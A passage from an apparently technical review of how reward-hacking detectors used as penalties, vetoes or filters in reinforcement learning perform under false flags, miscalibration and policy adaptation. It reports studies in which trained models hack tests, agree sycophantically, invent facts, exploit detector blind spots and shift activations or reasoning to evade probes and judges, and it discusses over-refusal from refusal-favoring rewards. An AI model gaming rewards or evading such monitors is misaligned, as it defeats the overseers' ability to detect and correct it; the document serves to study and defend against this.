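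Egashira and colleagues explain the difference with what they call conditional advantage, the average advantage, computed from true correctness, of outputs that contain the rewarded pattern. Common patterns caused collapse when their conditional advantage was negative and a plateau when it was positive. Rare patterns with a negative conditional advantage usually faded. The models could learn to solve about 90% of the problems honestly, so correct answers soon displaced these patterns. A rare hack may not fade on coding problems that a policy can hardly solve, because there are few correct answers to displace it.

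Error rates measured before training did not predict these outcomes. One verifier accepted answers within a margin on either side of the correct value, and another accepted them on one side only. The one-sided verifier made fewer errors at the start but led to worse results, because it pushed the model to consistently overestimate or underestimate. Likewise, Wong and colleagues found that simulated detectors with random errors suppressed hacking better than real detectors of similar accuracy.

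### False flags on one kind of honest work

Systematic false flags teach the policy to avoid whatever triggers them. Suppose 8% of honest attempts run a separate process to test their code, which raises their success rate from 35% to 50%. The detector mistakes half of these attempts for tampering but flags only 1% of other honest attempts, so f is still about 0.05. The table shows the average reward for each approach.

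| Rule | With the separate process | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| No detector | 0.50 | 0.35 |
| Fixed penalty, λ = 1 | 0.00 | 0.34 |
| Veto | 0.25 | 0.35 |
| Screening, attempts that remain | 0.50 | 0.35 |
| Shield without a penalty, blocked attempts continue without the process | 0.43 | 0.35 |

Under a penalty or a veto, the policy learns to drop the better approach. A soft gate has the same effect as the veto if the average scores match these flag rates. Screening still reinforces the better approach, but from half as many examples. The better approach also keeps its advantage under the shield, although a penalty of 0.17 per block would remove it.

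If the policy stops using the separate process, the false positive rate falls to about 0.01, and a cap of 0.10 then allows hacks in 11% of rollouts instead of 7%. A falling false positive rate can therefore mean that the policy has given up useful work and can hack more often without exceeding the cap.

Egashira and colleagues demonstrated this kind of avoidance in two models, using a verifier that rejected every correct answer written in English. One model learned to answer in Chinese. The other kept using English but repeated words until the language-detection program misclassified its answers. Both then learned the arithmetic, though later than usual, because the verifier accepted correct answers in these forms. When a verifier rejects every correct answer in a subject, the model has no such alternative and learns nothing in that subject.

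The most familiar example is over-refusal, in which a model trained to avoid harmful answers also refuses harmless requests that resemble harmful ones. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), a textbook, reports that several chat models released in 2023 refused innocent questions containing words such as "kill", and that the problem has since become less prominent. *Deactivating Refusal Triggers* (2026) traces over-refusal to harmless features that the model learned to associate with refusal. For example, "inject", "drop" and "execute" are ordinary terms in database work but also appear in harmful requests.

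Such associations can spread quickly. In *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026), models trained to refuse toxic prompts rejected more than 20% of prompts that only looked toxic, and their probability of refusing a normal prompt reached about 10% during the early and middle phases of training. These models learned from supervised examples of refusals, but a reward that favors refusal can have a similar effect in reinforcement learning. In *Multimodal Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning*, Yao, Wang and colleagues (2026) used such a reward to train a 2-billion-parameter model to answer questions about images. A stronger model judged 42.6% of its responses to be reward hacking, and 48.1% when the inputs were ambiguous. A reward that also compared responses with reference answers lowered these rates to 25.5% and 30.6%.

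A stronger signal makes the avoidance worse. Xu, Pathak and colleagues (2021), in *Detoxifying Language Models Risks Marginalizing Minority Voices*, applied four methods for reducing toxic text to GPT-2. Annotators had labeled African-American English as toxic too often in the training data, partly because many of them were unfamiliar with it. Before detoxification, GPT-2 was about three times worse at predicting this dialect than equivalent text in White-aligned English, as measured by perplexity. With one method at its strongest setting, it was almost 400 times worse. *Challenges in Detoxifying Language Models* (2021) also found that detoxification widened the gap between the dialects. Neither study used reinforcement learning, but raising λ with a biased detector would apply the same pressure.

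One remedy is to score the parts of a response separately. *Addressing Over-Refusal in LLMs with Competing Rewards* (2026) trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model with separate rewards for its reasoning and its final answer, so that it could reason through a risky request and still answer safely. The model had the best balance between safety and refusal among the open models of similar size and type that it was compared with. A coding developer could similarly apply the detector to the submitted files but not to harmless experiments made while producing them.

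### Scores that are wrong in size but right in order

A detector can rank rollouts well and still give scores that are too high or too low. *Faithful Latent Harm Monitors Work No Better Than the Models Own Behaviour* (2026) describes a detector as a ranking with a different pair of error rates at each cut-off. Comparing detectors at their own cut-offs therefore confuses ranking with calibration, since any detector catches more misbehavior if it flags more rollouts. The paper instead sets the cut-off to give a chosen number of false alarms.

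Resetting the cut-off protects a veto or a fixed penalty when the judge's scoring scale changes. Suppose a new version of the judge returns the square of each old score. A rollout that scored 0.7 now scores 0.49 and falls below a cut-off of 0.5. Lowering the cut-off to 0.25 restores exactly the old flags, because squaring doesn't change the order of the scores. A soft gate and a proportional penalty have no cut-off to reset, so the changed scores go directly into the reward.

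The next table applies two such distortions to the eight example rollouts and gives the total advantage of the three hacks.

| Scores | Veto, cut-off left at 0.5 | Veto, cut-off reset | Soft gate | Proportional penalty, λ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | −0.125 | −0.125 | +0.05 | +0.39 |
| Squared | +0.50 | −0.125 | +0.275 | +0.43 |
| Square root | −0.75 | −0.125 | −0.05 | +0.53 |

Squaring the detector's scores lowers them all, so hacks keep more of their reward under the gate. Taking the square root raises the scores and makes the gate stricter, but it also reduces the share of reward that honest solutions keep from 85% to 62%. In this group, the proportional penalty works less well under either distortion, because both reduce the difference between the average scores of hacks and honest attempts.

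Under a proportional penalty, adding the same amount to every score has no effect, because the amount cancels when the algorithm subtracts the group's mean. Under a gate, it doesn't cancel. If every score rises by 0.1, every passing attempt loses another 0.1 of reward while failures lose nothing. Changing λ can offset multiplication by a constant under either rule, but neither rule can correct a distortion that stretches one part of the scale and compresses another. *The Distributional Reward Critic Framework for Reinforcement Learning Under Perturbed Rewards* (2024) makes the general point that errors in continuous rewards can change which policy is optimal.

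How detector errors affect a cap depends on what the cap limits. Han's cap limited the average score, so distorting the scores without changing their order pushed the weights to their maximum or to zero. A developer can protect a cap on the flagged rate from this kind of distortion by resetting the cut-off.

### Error rates that change during training

Even random errors cause problems if their rates change while the rule stays the same. *It's Just a Small Weapon* (2026) measured how often detectors caught hacks by different models on coding problems with impossible tests, with each detector's cut-off set to flag 2% of honest passes. Without seeing the models' reasoning, the judge Claude Haiku 4.5 caught 86% of one model's hacks and 61% of those by models trained to have a particular character, mostly because the models hacked different tasks.

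In the running example, with f = 0.02 and p = 0.35, hacking is the worse choice under both a veto and a penalty of λ = 1 if the catch rate is 86%, but the better choice under both if it is 61%. If a policy's hacks shift from one set of tasks to another during training, the better choice could therefore change even though the detector stays the same.

A similar effect can occur as the model becomes more capable. Gupta and Joshi cite a verifier without reference answers that correctly rejected 68% of wrong answers from a weak model but only 17% from a strong one. It also wrongly rejected 49.0% of correct answers to the hardest quarter of problems, compared with 0.6% for the easiest quarter. If a detector behaved like this, its false-flag rate would be highest on the hardest problems, where honest solutions are rarest and the incentive to hack is strongest. However, these results come from fixed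 sets of answers, and Gupta and Joshi only hypothesize a similar drift in verifiers that have reference answers.

A fixed penalty, a gate or a veto doesn't respond to such changes, and a cap responds only through the flagged rate. When t falls, the same number of hacks produces fewer flags, so the cap lowers its penalty as hacks become harder to detect.

### Correcting for known error rates

If the error rates are known, the training code can correct the reward for them. *Reinforcement Learning with Perturbed Rewards* (2018) introduced such a correction for reinforcement learning, and El Mansouri and colleagues adapted it to GRPO. If a verifier accepts a share a of wrong answers and rejects a share b of correct ones, the corrected reward is

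(observed reward − a) / (1 − a − b)

On average, this equals 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. The equivalent for a detector is

corrected flag = (flag − f) / (t − f)

In the running example, a flag counts as 1.27 and no flag counts as −0.07. With these values, a hack scores 1 on average and an honest attempt scores 0.

Under a fixed penalty, correcting the flag is equivalent to multiplying λ by 1/(t − f), or 1.33, because the constant part of the correction cancels in the advantage. The correction lowers the break-even λ from 0.87 to 0.65, but choosing a larger λ without it would have the same effect on training.

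The correction is more useful for a veto. A pass earns 1.07 if the detector doesn't flag it and −0.27 if it does, while a failure still earns 0. A hack then earns zero on average, and an honest attempt earns p on average, however hard the problem is. This removes the veto's weakness on hard problems, although a falsely flagged solution now earns less than a failure.

When the verifier provides the only reward, the correction only shifts and rescales the rewards, so GRPO's division by their standard deviation cancels it. El Mansouri and colleagues therefore divide by an estimate of the true rewards' standard deviation. In one experiment, accuracy was 76.5% without a correction, 72.8% when they corrected only the rewards, and 79.1% when they also corrected the divisor. Their largest gain with a real reward model was from 52.5% to 59.2%. On coding tasks, where another reward model accepted 53%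 of wrong answers, accuracy rose only from 9.0% to 10.5%.

The correction requires many labels. By their formula, estimating t − f to within 10%, with 95% confidence, takes about 1,560 labeled hacks and as many honest attempts when t − f is 0.75, and about 14,000 of each when it is 0.25. If only 1% of rollouts are hacks, finding 1,560 by random review requires reading about 156,000 rollouts. El Mansouri and colleagues avoided this search by inserting errors into correct answers, but hacks written by a developer may be easier or harder to detect than those the policy produces.

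*Reinforcement Learning With Verifiable Yet Noisy Rewards Under Imperfect Verifiers* (Cai, Wang and colleagues, 2025) derives two corrections for verifier errors. The second needs only the share of correct answers that the verifier rejects. Gupta and Joshi explain that a small model can estimate this share during training by rechecking about 10% of the rejections. For a detector, a stronger reviewer would check a sample of flags, which would reveal false flags but not missed hacks.

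Outdated estimates weaken the correction. If t has fallen to 0.6 but the code still uses 0.8, a hack earns 0.27 under the corrected veto, which is more than an honest attempt earns on any problem with p below 0.27. The uncorrected veto is worse, because a hack would earn more than an honest attempt on any problem with p below 0.42.

A more basic limitation is the assumption that errors are random. Zhu and Kang (2026), in *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, trained a 7-billion-parameter model on mathematics problems in which half the reference answers were wrong in ways typical of a model. Cai's correction and four other modified algorithms did no better than plain GRPO, and all stayed more than three percentage points below training on clean data. Zhu and Kang also found that at least 16% of the supposedly wrong answers in the data they re-examined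 were correct, which explains some earlier reports that training tolerates entirely wrong answers.

### Recalibrating the detector

Recalibration requires labels from outside the training loop. Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026) prove in *Verifier Errors in RLVR* that a complete record of prompts, responses, rewards and model weights isn't enough to determine whether a verifier has accepted wrong answers, because the record would be the same if all of those answers were correct. Labels from audits distinguish the two cases. In the paper's experiments with a language model, a correction based on these labels reduced accepted errors and increased correct answers.

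An audit of a detector has to include rollouts that it did not flag. Suppose it flags 1,000 of 10,000 rollouts. Reviewers check 100 of the flagged rollouts and find 80 hacks, then check 300 of the unflagged ones and find 6. Scaling up gives about 800 caught hacks and 180 missed ones, so t is about 0.82 and f about 0.02. Because the estimate of missed hacks is based on only six cases, its 95% confidence interval runs from about 70 to 390, which puts t between 0.67 and 0.92. If t is 0.67, a veto only just deters hacking at p = 0.35.

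With new labels, the developer only needs to reset the cut-off for a veto or a fixed penalty. For a gate or a proportional penalty, the developer can fit a rising curve from raw scores to the observed share of hacks, as Han did. This curve corrects the size of the scores but doesn't change their order. If honest attempts that use a separate process score higher than real hacks, the detector needs better training data or a separate calibration for that type of work.

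To adjust a calibrated score for a different share of hacks, convert it to odds and use

new odds = old odds · (odds of hacking in the run / odds of hacking in the labeled data)

Calibrating to the current hack rate gives the right probability, but it weakens a soft gate when hacks are rare. If a hack's score fell from 0.7 to 0.09, the hack would keep 91% of its reward just as hacking began to spread. Calibrating on a fixed mix of hacks and honest attempts is better for deterrence, because the same evidence then reduces the reward by the same fraction throughout the run.

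## Setting the cut-off and the strength of the signal

A developer can use labels from an audit to measure the detector's true and false positive rates at each possible cut-off. The developer still has to choose a cut-off and decide how much each flag should reduce the reward. These choices interact because a lower cut-off produces more flags, and the penalty applies to each one.

### What a lower cut-off costs

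The reward-hacking detector in *Detecting Proxy Gaming in RL and LLM Alignment via Evaluator Stress Tests* (2025) caught 81.7% of hacks, and 78.4% of its flags were correct. Raising its cut-off from 0.6 to 0.8 increased the share of correct flags to about 85–90% but reduced the share of hacks caught to 65–70%. The paper recommends choosing a cut-off by weighing the consequences of unnecessary interventions against those of missed hacks.

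In reinforcement learning, the combining rule largely determines the consequences of the detector's errors. Under a veto, a hack would earn 0.18 on average at this detector's lower cut-off and about 0.33 at the higher one. An honest attempt in the running example earns at most 0.35, so the higher cut-off, though more precise, removes almost all of the deterrent. The share of flags that are correct is also a poor target because it changes with the share of attempts that are hacks, even if the detector stays the same.

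False flags weaken a veto less than they weaken a fixed penalty, so a veto justifies a much lower cut-off. With a penalty, lowering the cut-off strengthens deterrence only if each additional point of false flags brings more than one point of recall, whereas with a veto, each needs to bring only more than p points, or 0.35 in the running example.

Wong and colleagues used their general deception probe at three cut-offs. The first four columns below show their settings and measurements for the coding task. The other columns are calculated from the break-even conditions, with p = 0.35 for the penalty and the veto.

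| Intended f | Cut-off | Actual f | t | Break-even λ | Veto: honest reward minus hack's | Lowest p at which a penalty can work |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.85 | 0.8% | 13% | 5.3 | −0.52 | 0.06 |
| 5% | 0.48 | 9.6% | 51% | 1.6 | −0.17 | 0.19 |
| 10% | 0.29 | 39.7% | 88% | 1.3 | +0.09 | 0.45 |

The last column is f/t, the solve rate below which a penalty that deters hacking also makes an empty file the best choice.

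A veto deters hacking only at the lowest cut-off, where the probe flags almost 40% of honest attempts. A fixed penalty fails at that cut-off because, at the break-even λ, an honest attempt earns about −0.18, so the policy does better by giving up. The middle cut-off works with a penalty somewhat above 1.6. The highest cut-off could work in theory with a penalty above 5.3, but the probe would miss 87% of hacks, and a policy that learned to produce only those hacks would not be deterred.

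False flags do less harm if a person checks them before they affect the reward. Cundy and Gleave (2025), in *Preference Learning with Lie Detectors can Induce Honesty or Evasion*, simulated a system in which a lie detector sends suspicious answers to a careful labeler, so a false flag takes up labeling time but doesn't reduce the reward. Raising the false positive rate from 0 to 25% increased the true positive rate from 35% to 99.8%. With GRPO, high true positive rates led to honest policies, while low ones could lead to policies that evaded the detector and lied in over 85% of their answers.

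In this system, an undetected lie earned 2 points, a true answer 1 and a detected lie −1. If the detector's errors were random and stayed fixed, a true answer would earn more on average than a lie whenever t, the share of lies detected, was above one third. Even at the strictest cut-off, t was close to one third, so a developer who expects the policy to adapt needs t to be well above that.

### Scores just below the cut-off

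With a hard cut-off, a hack gets the full penalty if its detector score is above the cut-off and none if it is below. Suppose the cut-off is 0.5, λ = 1, and three hacks pass the tests with detector scores of 0.45, 0.55 and 0.95. Their rewards are 1, 0 and 0. Reducing a score from 0.95 to 0.55 doesn't change the reward, but reducing it from 0.55 to 0.45 raises the reward by a full point. If the policy's rollouts vary in score, the update reinforces those that score even slightly below the cut-off, and lower scores earn no extra reward.

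The same jump affects honest work. A correct solution with a score of 0.51 loses as much as an obvious hack, even though a solution with almost the same score loses nothing.

The penalty can instead rise linearly between two cut-offs. If it starts at 0.3 and reaches its maximum at 0.7, the three hacks receive rewards of 0.625, 0.375 and 0, and dropping below 0.5 no longer brings a sudden gain. Drawing a new cut-off at random between 0.3 and 0.7 for each rollout has the same effect on average, but adds noise. Both methods keep the incentive to lower the detector's score but spread it over a wider range. A fully proportional penalty spreads it over the whole scale.

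A judge that answers only "yes" or "no" can produce either a proportional penalty or a hard cut-off, depending on how the developer reads its answer. If the judge gives "yes" a probability of 45% and the developer samples the answer, the judge flags the rollout 45% of the time, so a fixed penalty is on average proportional to that probability. If the developer always takes the more likely answer, the judge has a hard cut-off at 50%.

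### Scores too coarse for the intended rate

If a judge returns whole numbers from 0 to 10, there are at most eleven cut-offs that flag anything, and fewer if its scores cluster. *Reference-Free Rating of LLM Responses via Latent Information* (2025) tested 12 judge models on a scale from 1 to 10. Responses that people or models had preferred often scored above 8, rejected ones scored only slightly lower, and ties were frequent. These judges were rating quality, but a misbehavior judge's scores can cluster in the same way.

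If a detector gives many honest rollouts its highest score, no cut-off can lower the false positive rate to the target. In Wong and colleagues' biography task, Qwen3 235B flagged 25% of honest responses even at the strictest cut-off, or 19% when it reasoned before scoring. DeepSeek V4 Flash, a coding judge, still flagged 11% of honest attempts at its strictest cut-off and caught 84% of hacks.

A developer could lower the second judge's false-positive rate from 11% to 5% by ignoring a random 55% of its flags, but this would also reduce its recall to 38%. Under a veto at p = 0.35, a hack would then earn 0.62 on average and honest work 0.33. With all the flags kept, a hack earns 0.16 and honest work 0.31, so in this case it is much better to accept the 11% rate.

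Finer scores are a better solution. *Auditing the Judge* (2026) divides the judge's probability of "yes" by the combined probability of "yes" and "no". This produces a continuous score from a single answer, but requires access to the judge's token probabilities. If the judge gives numerical scores, they can be averaged, weighted by their probabilities. Suppose one rollout has a 60% chance of a 3 and a 40% chance of a 4, and another has a 60% chance of a 3 and a 40% chance of a 2. The most likely score is 3 for both, but the averages are 3.4 and 2.6. *TrustJudge* (2025) proves that discrete scores can lose such differences, while a score based on the whole distribution keeps them.

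Too few labels also make a cut-off imprecise. The biography test set had 93 responses, and the reported rates imply that 59 of them were honest. A 5% target then means three false flags, and the 95% confidence interval for the false-flag rate runs from about 1% to 14%.

An easier way to check the cut-off is to look at the first steps of training. If the starting model almost never hacks, nearly every early flag is false, so the flag rate approximates the false-positive rate. Wong and colleagues' runs produce 5,120 rollouts in 20 steps, enough to estimate a 5% rate to within about one percentage point. They mention this method as an alternative to setting cut-offs on labeled data from the task. It would have shown immediately that the probe meant to flag 10% of honest work was flagging about 40%.

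### The experiments of Wong and colleagues

The most detailed evidence on cut-offs and penalty weights comes from the same study. Wong and colleagues trained the 4-billion-parameter model Qwen3-4B with its written reasoning switched off, so the detectors could use only its answers or activations. They built two tasks in addition to the coding task.

| Task | What earns reward | How the model cheats |
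|---|---|---|
| Coding | 3 points for passing the tests and 0.5 for code that compiles | It redefines the test function |
| Medical chat | 1 point for agreeing with a physician's answer, or 0.5 for agreeing only with the patient's wrong guess | It agrees with the patient |
| Biography | The number of factual claims (counted double), the share that are true, and writing quality | It invents facts |

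They ran each setting ten times with the training data in a different order. Coding and medical runs lasted 400 steps, and biography runs lasted 200. They counted a coding run as hacked if hacks outnumbered correct answers, or if the model degenerated, meaning its rate of correct answers fell below half the starting model's.

The simplest intervention in coding was a fixed penalty of 3 points, equal to the reward for passing. The cut-off was meant to flag about 5% of honest work. Most runs still ended in hacking, both with the probe and with Qwen3 235B as the judge.

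The break-even condition partly explains this. In units of the reward for passing, the probe's penalty had to be 1.6 to break even at a solve rate of 35%, but it was only 1. A hack earned about 0.49 and honest work 0.25. With the judge, a hack earned 0.33 and honest work 0.32, and at the starting solve rate of 20% hacking earned clearly more. Both penalties were therefore too small even before the policy learned to evade the detectors.

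### How much the detector dominates the reward

To compare different interventions on one scale, Wong and colleagues defined "monitor reward dominance":

dominance = average over the first 20 steps of |penalty| / (|reward for compiling| + |reward for correctness|)

If all programs compile and 20% are correct at the start of a coding run, the average task reward is about 0.5 + 3·0.2 = 1.1. With a 3-point penalty and a false positive rate of 9.6%, the average penalty is 0.29, so the dominance (the average penalty divided by the average task reward) is about 0.26. The dominance is 0.02 at the strictest cut-off and 1.08 at the lowest, where the total penalty exceeds the total task reward.

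These early steps come before hacking emerges, so the measure mostly counts false flags. A detector with perfect recall and no false flags would have a dominance near zero but could stop hacking completely. Dominance is useful for comparing settings of one detector, where recall and false flags rise together, but a poor basis for choosing between detectors.

The researchers varied the signal in three ways.

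| | Weak signal | Medium signal | Strong signal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rule | Screening | Fixed penalty above a cut-off | Proportional penalty |
| Maximum penalty, as a multiple of the reward for passing | 0.5 | 1 | 2 |
| Intended false positive rate, probe | 1% | 5% | 10% |
| False positive rate, judge | 2.1% | 3.5% | Highest possible |

Because the judge's cut-off was only 0.3, Wong and colleagues rescaled its scores for the proportional penalty. A score of 0.3 became 0.5, and scores on either side moved in proportion, so that 0.1 became 0.17 and 0.65 became 0.75. Without this change, the judge's low scores would have made the penalty much smaller than intended.

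### Weak signals, strong signals

With a low weight or a strict cut-off, the policy learned to hack without needing to evade the detector, because the occasional penalty took away less reward than hacking added. Fewer runs ended in hacking as dominance rose (r = −0.65).

Stronger signals also led to more evasion. For probes, the researchers measured evasion by scoring the same text on the starting model's activations and on the trained model's. They call the change in score representation drift, and a negative value means that the probe has become less able to recognize the text. Drift was more negative when dominance was higher (r = −0.24), but dominance accounted for only about 6% of the variation in drift. The judge settings all had a dominance between 0 and 0.15, too narrow a range for a similar analysis.

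Screening prevented drift in the probe runs, but the policy still learned hacks that the probe already missed. Screening gave no benefit with judges.

The collapse mentioned earlier, in which 40% of runs ended with only wrong answers, occurred under the strongest setting, a proportional penalty with a weight of 2. These wrong answers had lower detector scores, so they could earn more than honest attempts. The penalty rises in proportion to the detector score, up to 6 points, so a program that compiles but makes no attempt at the problem and has a detector score of 0.03 earns 0.5 − 0.18 = 0.32. An honest attempt with a 20% chance of passing earns 1.1 minus 6 times its average detector score. If that average is above 0.13, the honest attempt earns less than the useless program, and 0.13 is easy to reach with a probe that flags honest work as often as this one.

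In the collapsed run that Wong and colleagues describe in detail, nearly all flags were false. Collapse was rare, occurring in 12 of 670 training runs. Each setting had ten runs, so a rate of 40% has a 95% confidence interval of 12–74%.

A low cut-off caused a less visible problem in another run. The probe initially flagged about 60% of rollouts, all of them honest, and by step 400 it flagged almost none. The run looked like a success because no hacking appeared, but the probe's recall on known hacks had fallen from 89% to 48%. With a penalty of λ = 1 and p = 0.35, a hack would now earn 0.52, more than an honest attempt. If the policy had discovered the hack later in training, the detector would no longer have deterred it.

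### Detectors with random errors

Wong and colleagues simulated detectors by randomly reversing 10%, 30% or 50% of the correct labels, which left no pattern for a policy to exploit. The simulated detectors with 90% and 70% accuracy matched or outperformed real detectors of similar or higher accuracy at both reducing hacking and preserving performance.

With the 90% detector, the policy learned to solve problems. Wong and colleagues attribute this to the expected rewards given earlier, which were 0.8 for a hack and 1.25 for an honest attempt with a 35% chance of passing.

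However, the solve rate was 35% around the time hacking usually broke out. At the starting rate of 20%, an honest attempt earns 0.8 points, the same as a hack, and on harder problems it earns less. With the 70% detector, a hack earns 1.4 points and honest work earns only 0.65, even at a 35% solve rate. Expected reward alone therefore can't explain why this detector did as well as real ones.

Some of these comparisons are also uneven because the detectors differ in accuracy. The 90% detector has a gap of 0.8 between t and f, while the judge, with an accuracy of 86%, has a gap of 0.64. The fairest comparison is between the simulated 70% detector, with a gap of 0.40, and the probe, with a gap of 0.41 and an accuracy of 76%. The simulated detector did at least as well as the probe despite being slightly worse at separating hacks from honest work, which is good evidence that the pattern of errors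 matters.

### Better detectors and easier problems

Judges that perform similarly before training can lead to different results when used as penalties. Qwen3 235B and GLM 5.1 both caught 67% of hacks before training, with false positive rates of 3.5% and 4.2%. But policies trained with GLM 5.1 hacked less and later solved 19.4% of test problems without the loophole, compared with 12.7% for Qwen3 235B. In general, more capable judges lost less accuracy during training. Letting a judge reason before scoring did not reliably help, because it made Qwen3 235B more accurate by the end of training but GLM 5.1 less accurate.

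Changing judges after the policy has adapted may offer little protection. In three runs with Qwen3 235B as the training judge, its accuracy fell by 43%. On the same rollouts, the accuracy of three judges not used in training fell by 30–34%.

Wong and colleagues also tested a probe trained on hacks from three earlier runs of the coding task. When they repeated those runs with the same random seeds, none ended in hacking, and the probe's scores did not drift. With new seeds, the probe still suppressed hacking, but drift averaged −0.32, about as large as with the general probe. Training a detector on a run's own hacks and then repeating the run would be too expensive for most developers.

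Easier problems reduced the incentive to hack, with or without a detector. Hacking emerged 70 steps later on average on the easy problem set than on the hard one, and even the policies that hacked performed about 4 percentage points better afterwards. Doubling the easy runs to 800 steps hardly changed the results, so easier problems did more than delay hacking. This fits the break-even condition, under which the necessary penalty for the general probe at its middle cut-off falls from 1.9 at a solve rate of 20% to 1.2 at 49%. Giving partial credit for passing some tests, which also makes rewards less sparse, had no clear effect.

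### Applying the lessons to two other tasks

For the medical and biography tasks, the researchers lowered the cut-offs and replaced the hardest training examples with easier ones. They also used a stronger judge, and switched to screening when the detector was a probe.

In medical chat, the original probe caught only 18% of sycophantic answers, flagged 10% of the others and had no effect on hacking. At the lower cut-off, it caught 75% of sycophantic answers and flagged 48% of the others. With all the changes together, hacking fell by 22.4 percentage points compared with training without a detector, reaching the level of a model trained without the loophole. Performance fell by 1.2 points. The improved judge reduced hacking by 23.2 points with no loss of performance.

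The probe succeeded even though it was a weak detector, with an AUC of 0.65. Its use for screening helps explain why. Removing 75% of sycophantic answers and 48% of the rest roughly halves the odds that a remaining answer is sycophantic. False flags reduce the amount of data but don't penalize honest answers. Sycophancy also earned only half as much reward as a correct diagnosis, so the policy had less to gain from it than from hacking the coding tests.

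Results for biographies depended much more on the detector. Both scores in the table run from 0 to 1, and the detail score reaches 1 at 15 claims.

| Model | Detail | Share of claims supported |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.30 | 0.23 |
| Trained without the loophole | 0.37 | 0.49 |
| Trained with the loophole, no detector | 0.96 | 0.11 |
| Original judge | 0.93 | 0.09 |
| Improved judge | 0.40 | 0.32 |
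| Original probe | 0.93 | 0.10 |
| Improved probe | 0.88 | 0.11 |

The improved judge reduced hacking, as Wong and colleagues define it, by 86.2 points, to zero. This required both the lower cut-off and the stronger judge. But the model's claims were still less accurate than those of a model trained without the loophole.

The improved probe reduced hacking by only 9 points. Its new cut-off raised recall from 62% to 68% and false flags from 27% to 32%, so the gap between them hardly changed. In training, the probe caught only about 30% of the hacks that emerged, and no cut-off chosen on the old data could have corrected for that. Screening and easier examples made this probe's results slightly worse.

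Wong and colleagues recommend accepting many false flags to get high recall. Their results support this for screening and for the improved judges, but the same cut-offs are risky when the penalty is large, as the degenerate runs show. A developer who lowers the cut-off should also check that honest work still earns more reward than giving up.

### What changed from the earlier versions

The same researchers published preliminary results in December 2025, based on three 200-step coding runs per setting. They concluded then that penalties prevented hacking better than screening did. A penalty based on a probe eliminated hacking in all three runs, while screening with perfect labels left a hacking rate of only 0.9%.

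Screening with perfect labels failed in four of ten 400-step runs because it kept correct solutions that also overwrote the tests. The later paper still recommends screening when the detector is a probe, because its new measurements of drift showed that penalties cause it. The successful 2025 probe had been trained on hacks from the same environment. The later experiments confirm that such a probe can suppress hacking, but also show that its accuracy may decline at the same time.

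Claims about the overall benefit also became more cautious. *Mitigating Reward Hacking with RL Training Interventions*, an intermediate version with two tasks, reported that the best interventions matched the performance of models trained without a loophole, with no significant increase in hacking. An earlier abstract of the three-task study by Wong and colleagues reported that better design reduced hacking from 70–100% to 0%. The November 2026 paper reports only that some interventions returned hacking to its level before training, and that none fully eliminated it without affecting performance.

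All these results come from one small model that did not write out its reasoning. A larger model might find subtler hacks, and written reasoning would change the evidence available to a judge. The researchers also knew each loophole in advance and could label every hack, so they could measure recall during training and, in several cases, set the cut-off using data from the task. A developer facing unknown hacks can still measure false flags early in a run, but has no comparable way to measure recall until someone finds the hacks.

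## What happens when the policy learns to satisfy the detector

A detector's recall is hard to measure, and it changes once the detector affects the reward. Under every combining rule, a hack that the detector doesn't flag keeps all or most of its reward. Training therefore reinforces the hacks that the detector misses, and the recall measured before training no longer applies.

### Selection for the detector's misses

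In the earlier example, the detector catches 87% of the common kind of hack but only 17% of a rarer kind, which makes up a tenth of all hacks. Under a veto, the average reward is 0.13 for the common kind, 0.33 for an honest attempt and 0.83 for the rarer kind. Suppose 20% of rollouts are hacks at the start.

For illustration, we assume that each update multiplies the share of each kind of rollout by exp(2 × its average reward) and then rescales the shares so that they sum to 100%.

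| Updates | Honest | Often-caught hacks | Rarely caught hacks | Catch rate over all hacks | Flagged rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 80% | 18% | 2% | 0.80 | 0.20 |
| 1 | 82% | 12% | 6% | 0.65 | 0.16 |
| 2 | 78% | 8% | 14% | 0.42 | 0.13 |
| 3 | 64% | 4% | 32% | 0.25 | 0.12 |
| 4 | 42% | 2% | 56% | 0.19 | 0.13 |
| 6 | 9% | 0.2% | 91% | 0.17 | 0.16 |

Hacking falls slightly at first, then becomes the dominant behavior, while the flagged rate stays below its starting value. The detector and the kinds of hack stay the same throughout, and only the proportion of each kind changes.

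With small updates, the average catch rate falls at a speed proportional to the variance in catch rates across kinds of hack. Under a fixed penalty, the speed is also proportional to λ. If the detector caught every kind equally often, selection among them would not lower the average. This helps explain why the simulated detectors with random errors did so well in Wong and colleagues' experiments.

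Ward, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL*, tested this with a detector they knew would catch every hack of one kind and no others. They trained Qwen3-8B on Countdown-Code, an arithmetic task in which the policy returns both a solution and its test. Before reinforcement learning, 2.0% of attempts were detectable hacks, and 1.6% were one particular kind of undetectable hack. Penalizing flagged attempts eliminated the detectable hacks, but that undetectable kind rose to about 26% of attempts. The size of the penalty made little difference because it never applied to hacks the detector missed. A developer relying on this detector would have concluded that the policy didn't hack at all.

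Penalties can work much better when the labels are complete. *Countdown-Code* (2026), which introduced the task, based its penalty on the true hack labels. Hacking stayed below 20%, and the true success rate recovered and kept improving. Larger penalties also reduced hacking on two other coding benchmarks, from 38% to 15% on one and from 14% to 3% on the other. This study used a different model, Qwen2.5-7B, so the two studies are only loosely comparable.

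### Existing blind spots and changed evidence

In Ward and colleagues' experiment, the policy only had to find a hack that the detector already missed. A policy can also keep the same hack and change the detector's input, such as its own activations or written reasoning.

For probes, we can tell these two processes apart using the representation drift that Wong and colleagues measured. If the probe misses a hack on the starting model's activations, the blind spot existed before training. Any further drop in the score on the trained model's activations comes from changes inside the policy. In all runs with a probe penalty, the policy first learned hacks that the probe already missed, and its activations shifted only after hacking had become dominant. Testing only the final policy would not have shown this order.

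The distinction is less clear for judges, which read only text. Wong and colleagues looked for features of the text that were more common in missed hacks. One feature appeared in 5% of hacks in runs without a detector and in 29% of hacks in runs with a judge. But its correlation with the judge's accuracy was only −0.03, so it explains few of the misses by itself.

Labeling the missed hacks can help close an existing blind spot in the detector. If the policy's activations have shifted, the developer can instead run the probe on a frozen copy of the starting model, although the policy can still learn to write text that the probe misclassifies.

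### Reasoning that stops revealing the hack

Baker and colleagues studied the second process in written reasoning. They gave small code repositories with some failing tests to a reasoning model less capable than OpenAI's best at the time. The model earned its reward by making all the tests pass. The researchers told it in the prompt not to edit the tests, but it could still do so. They counted only cheating that changed the tests, so the measured rates are lower bounds.

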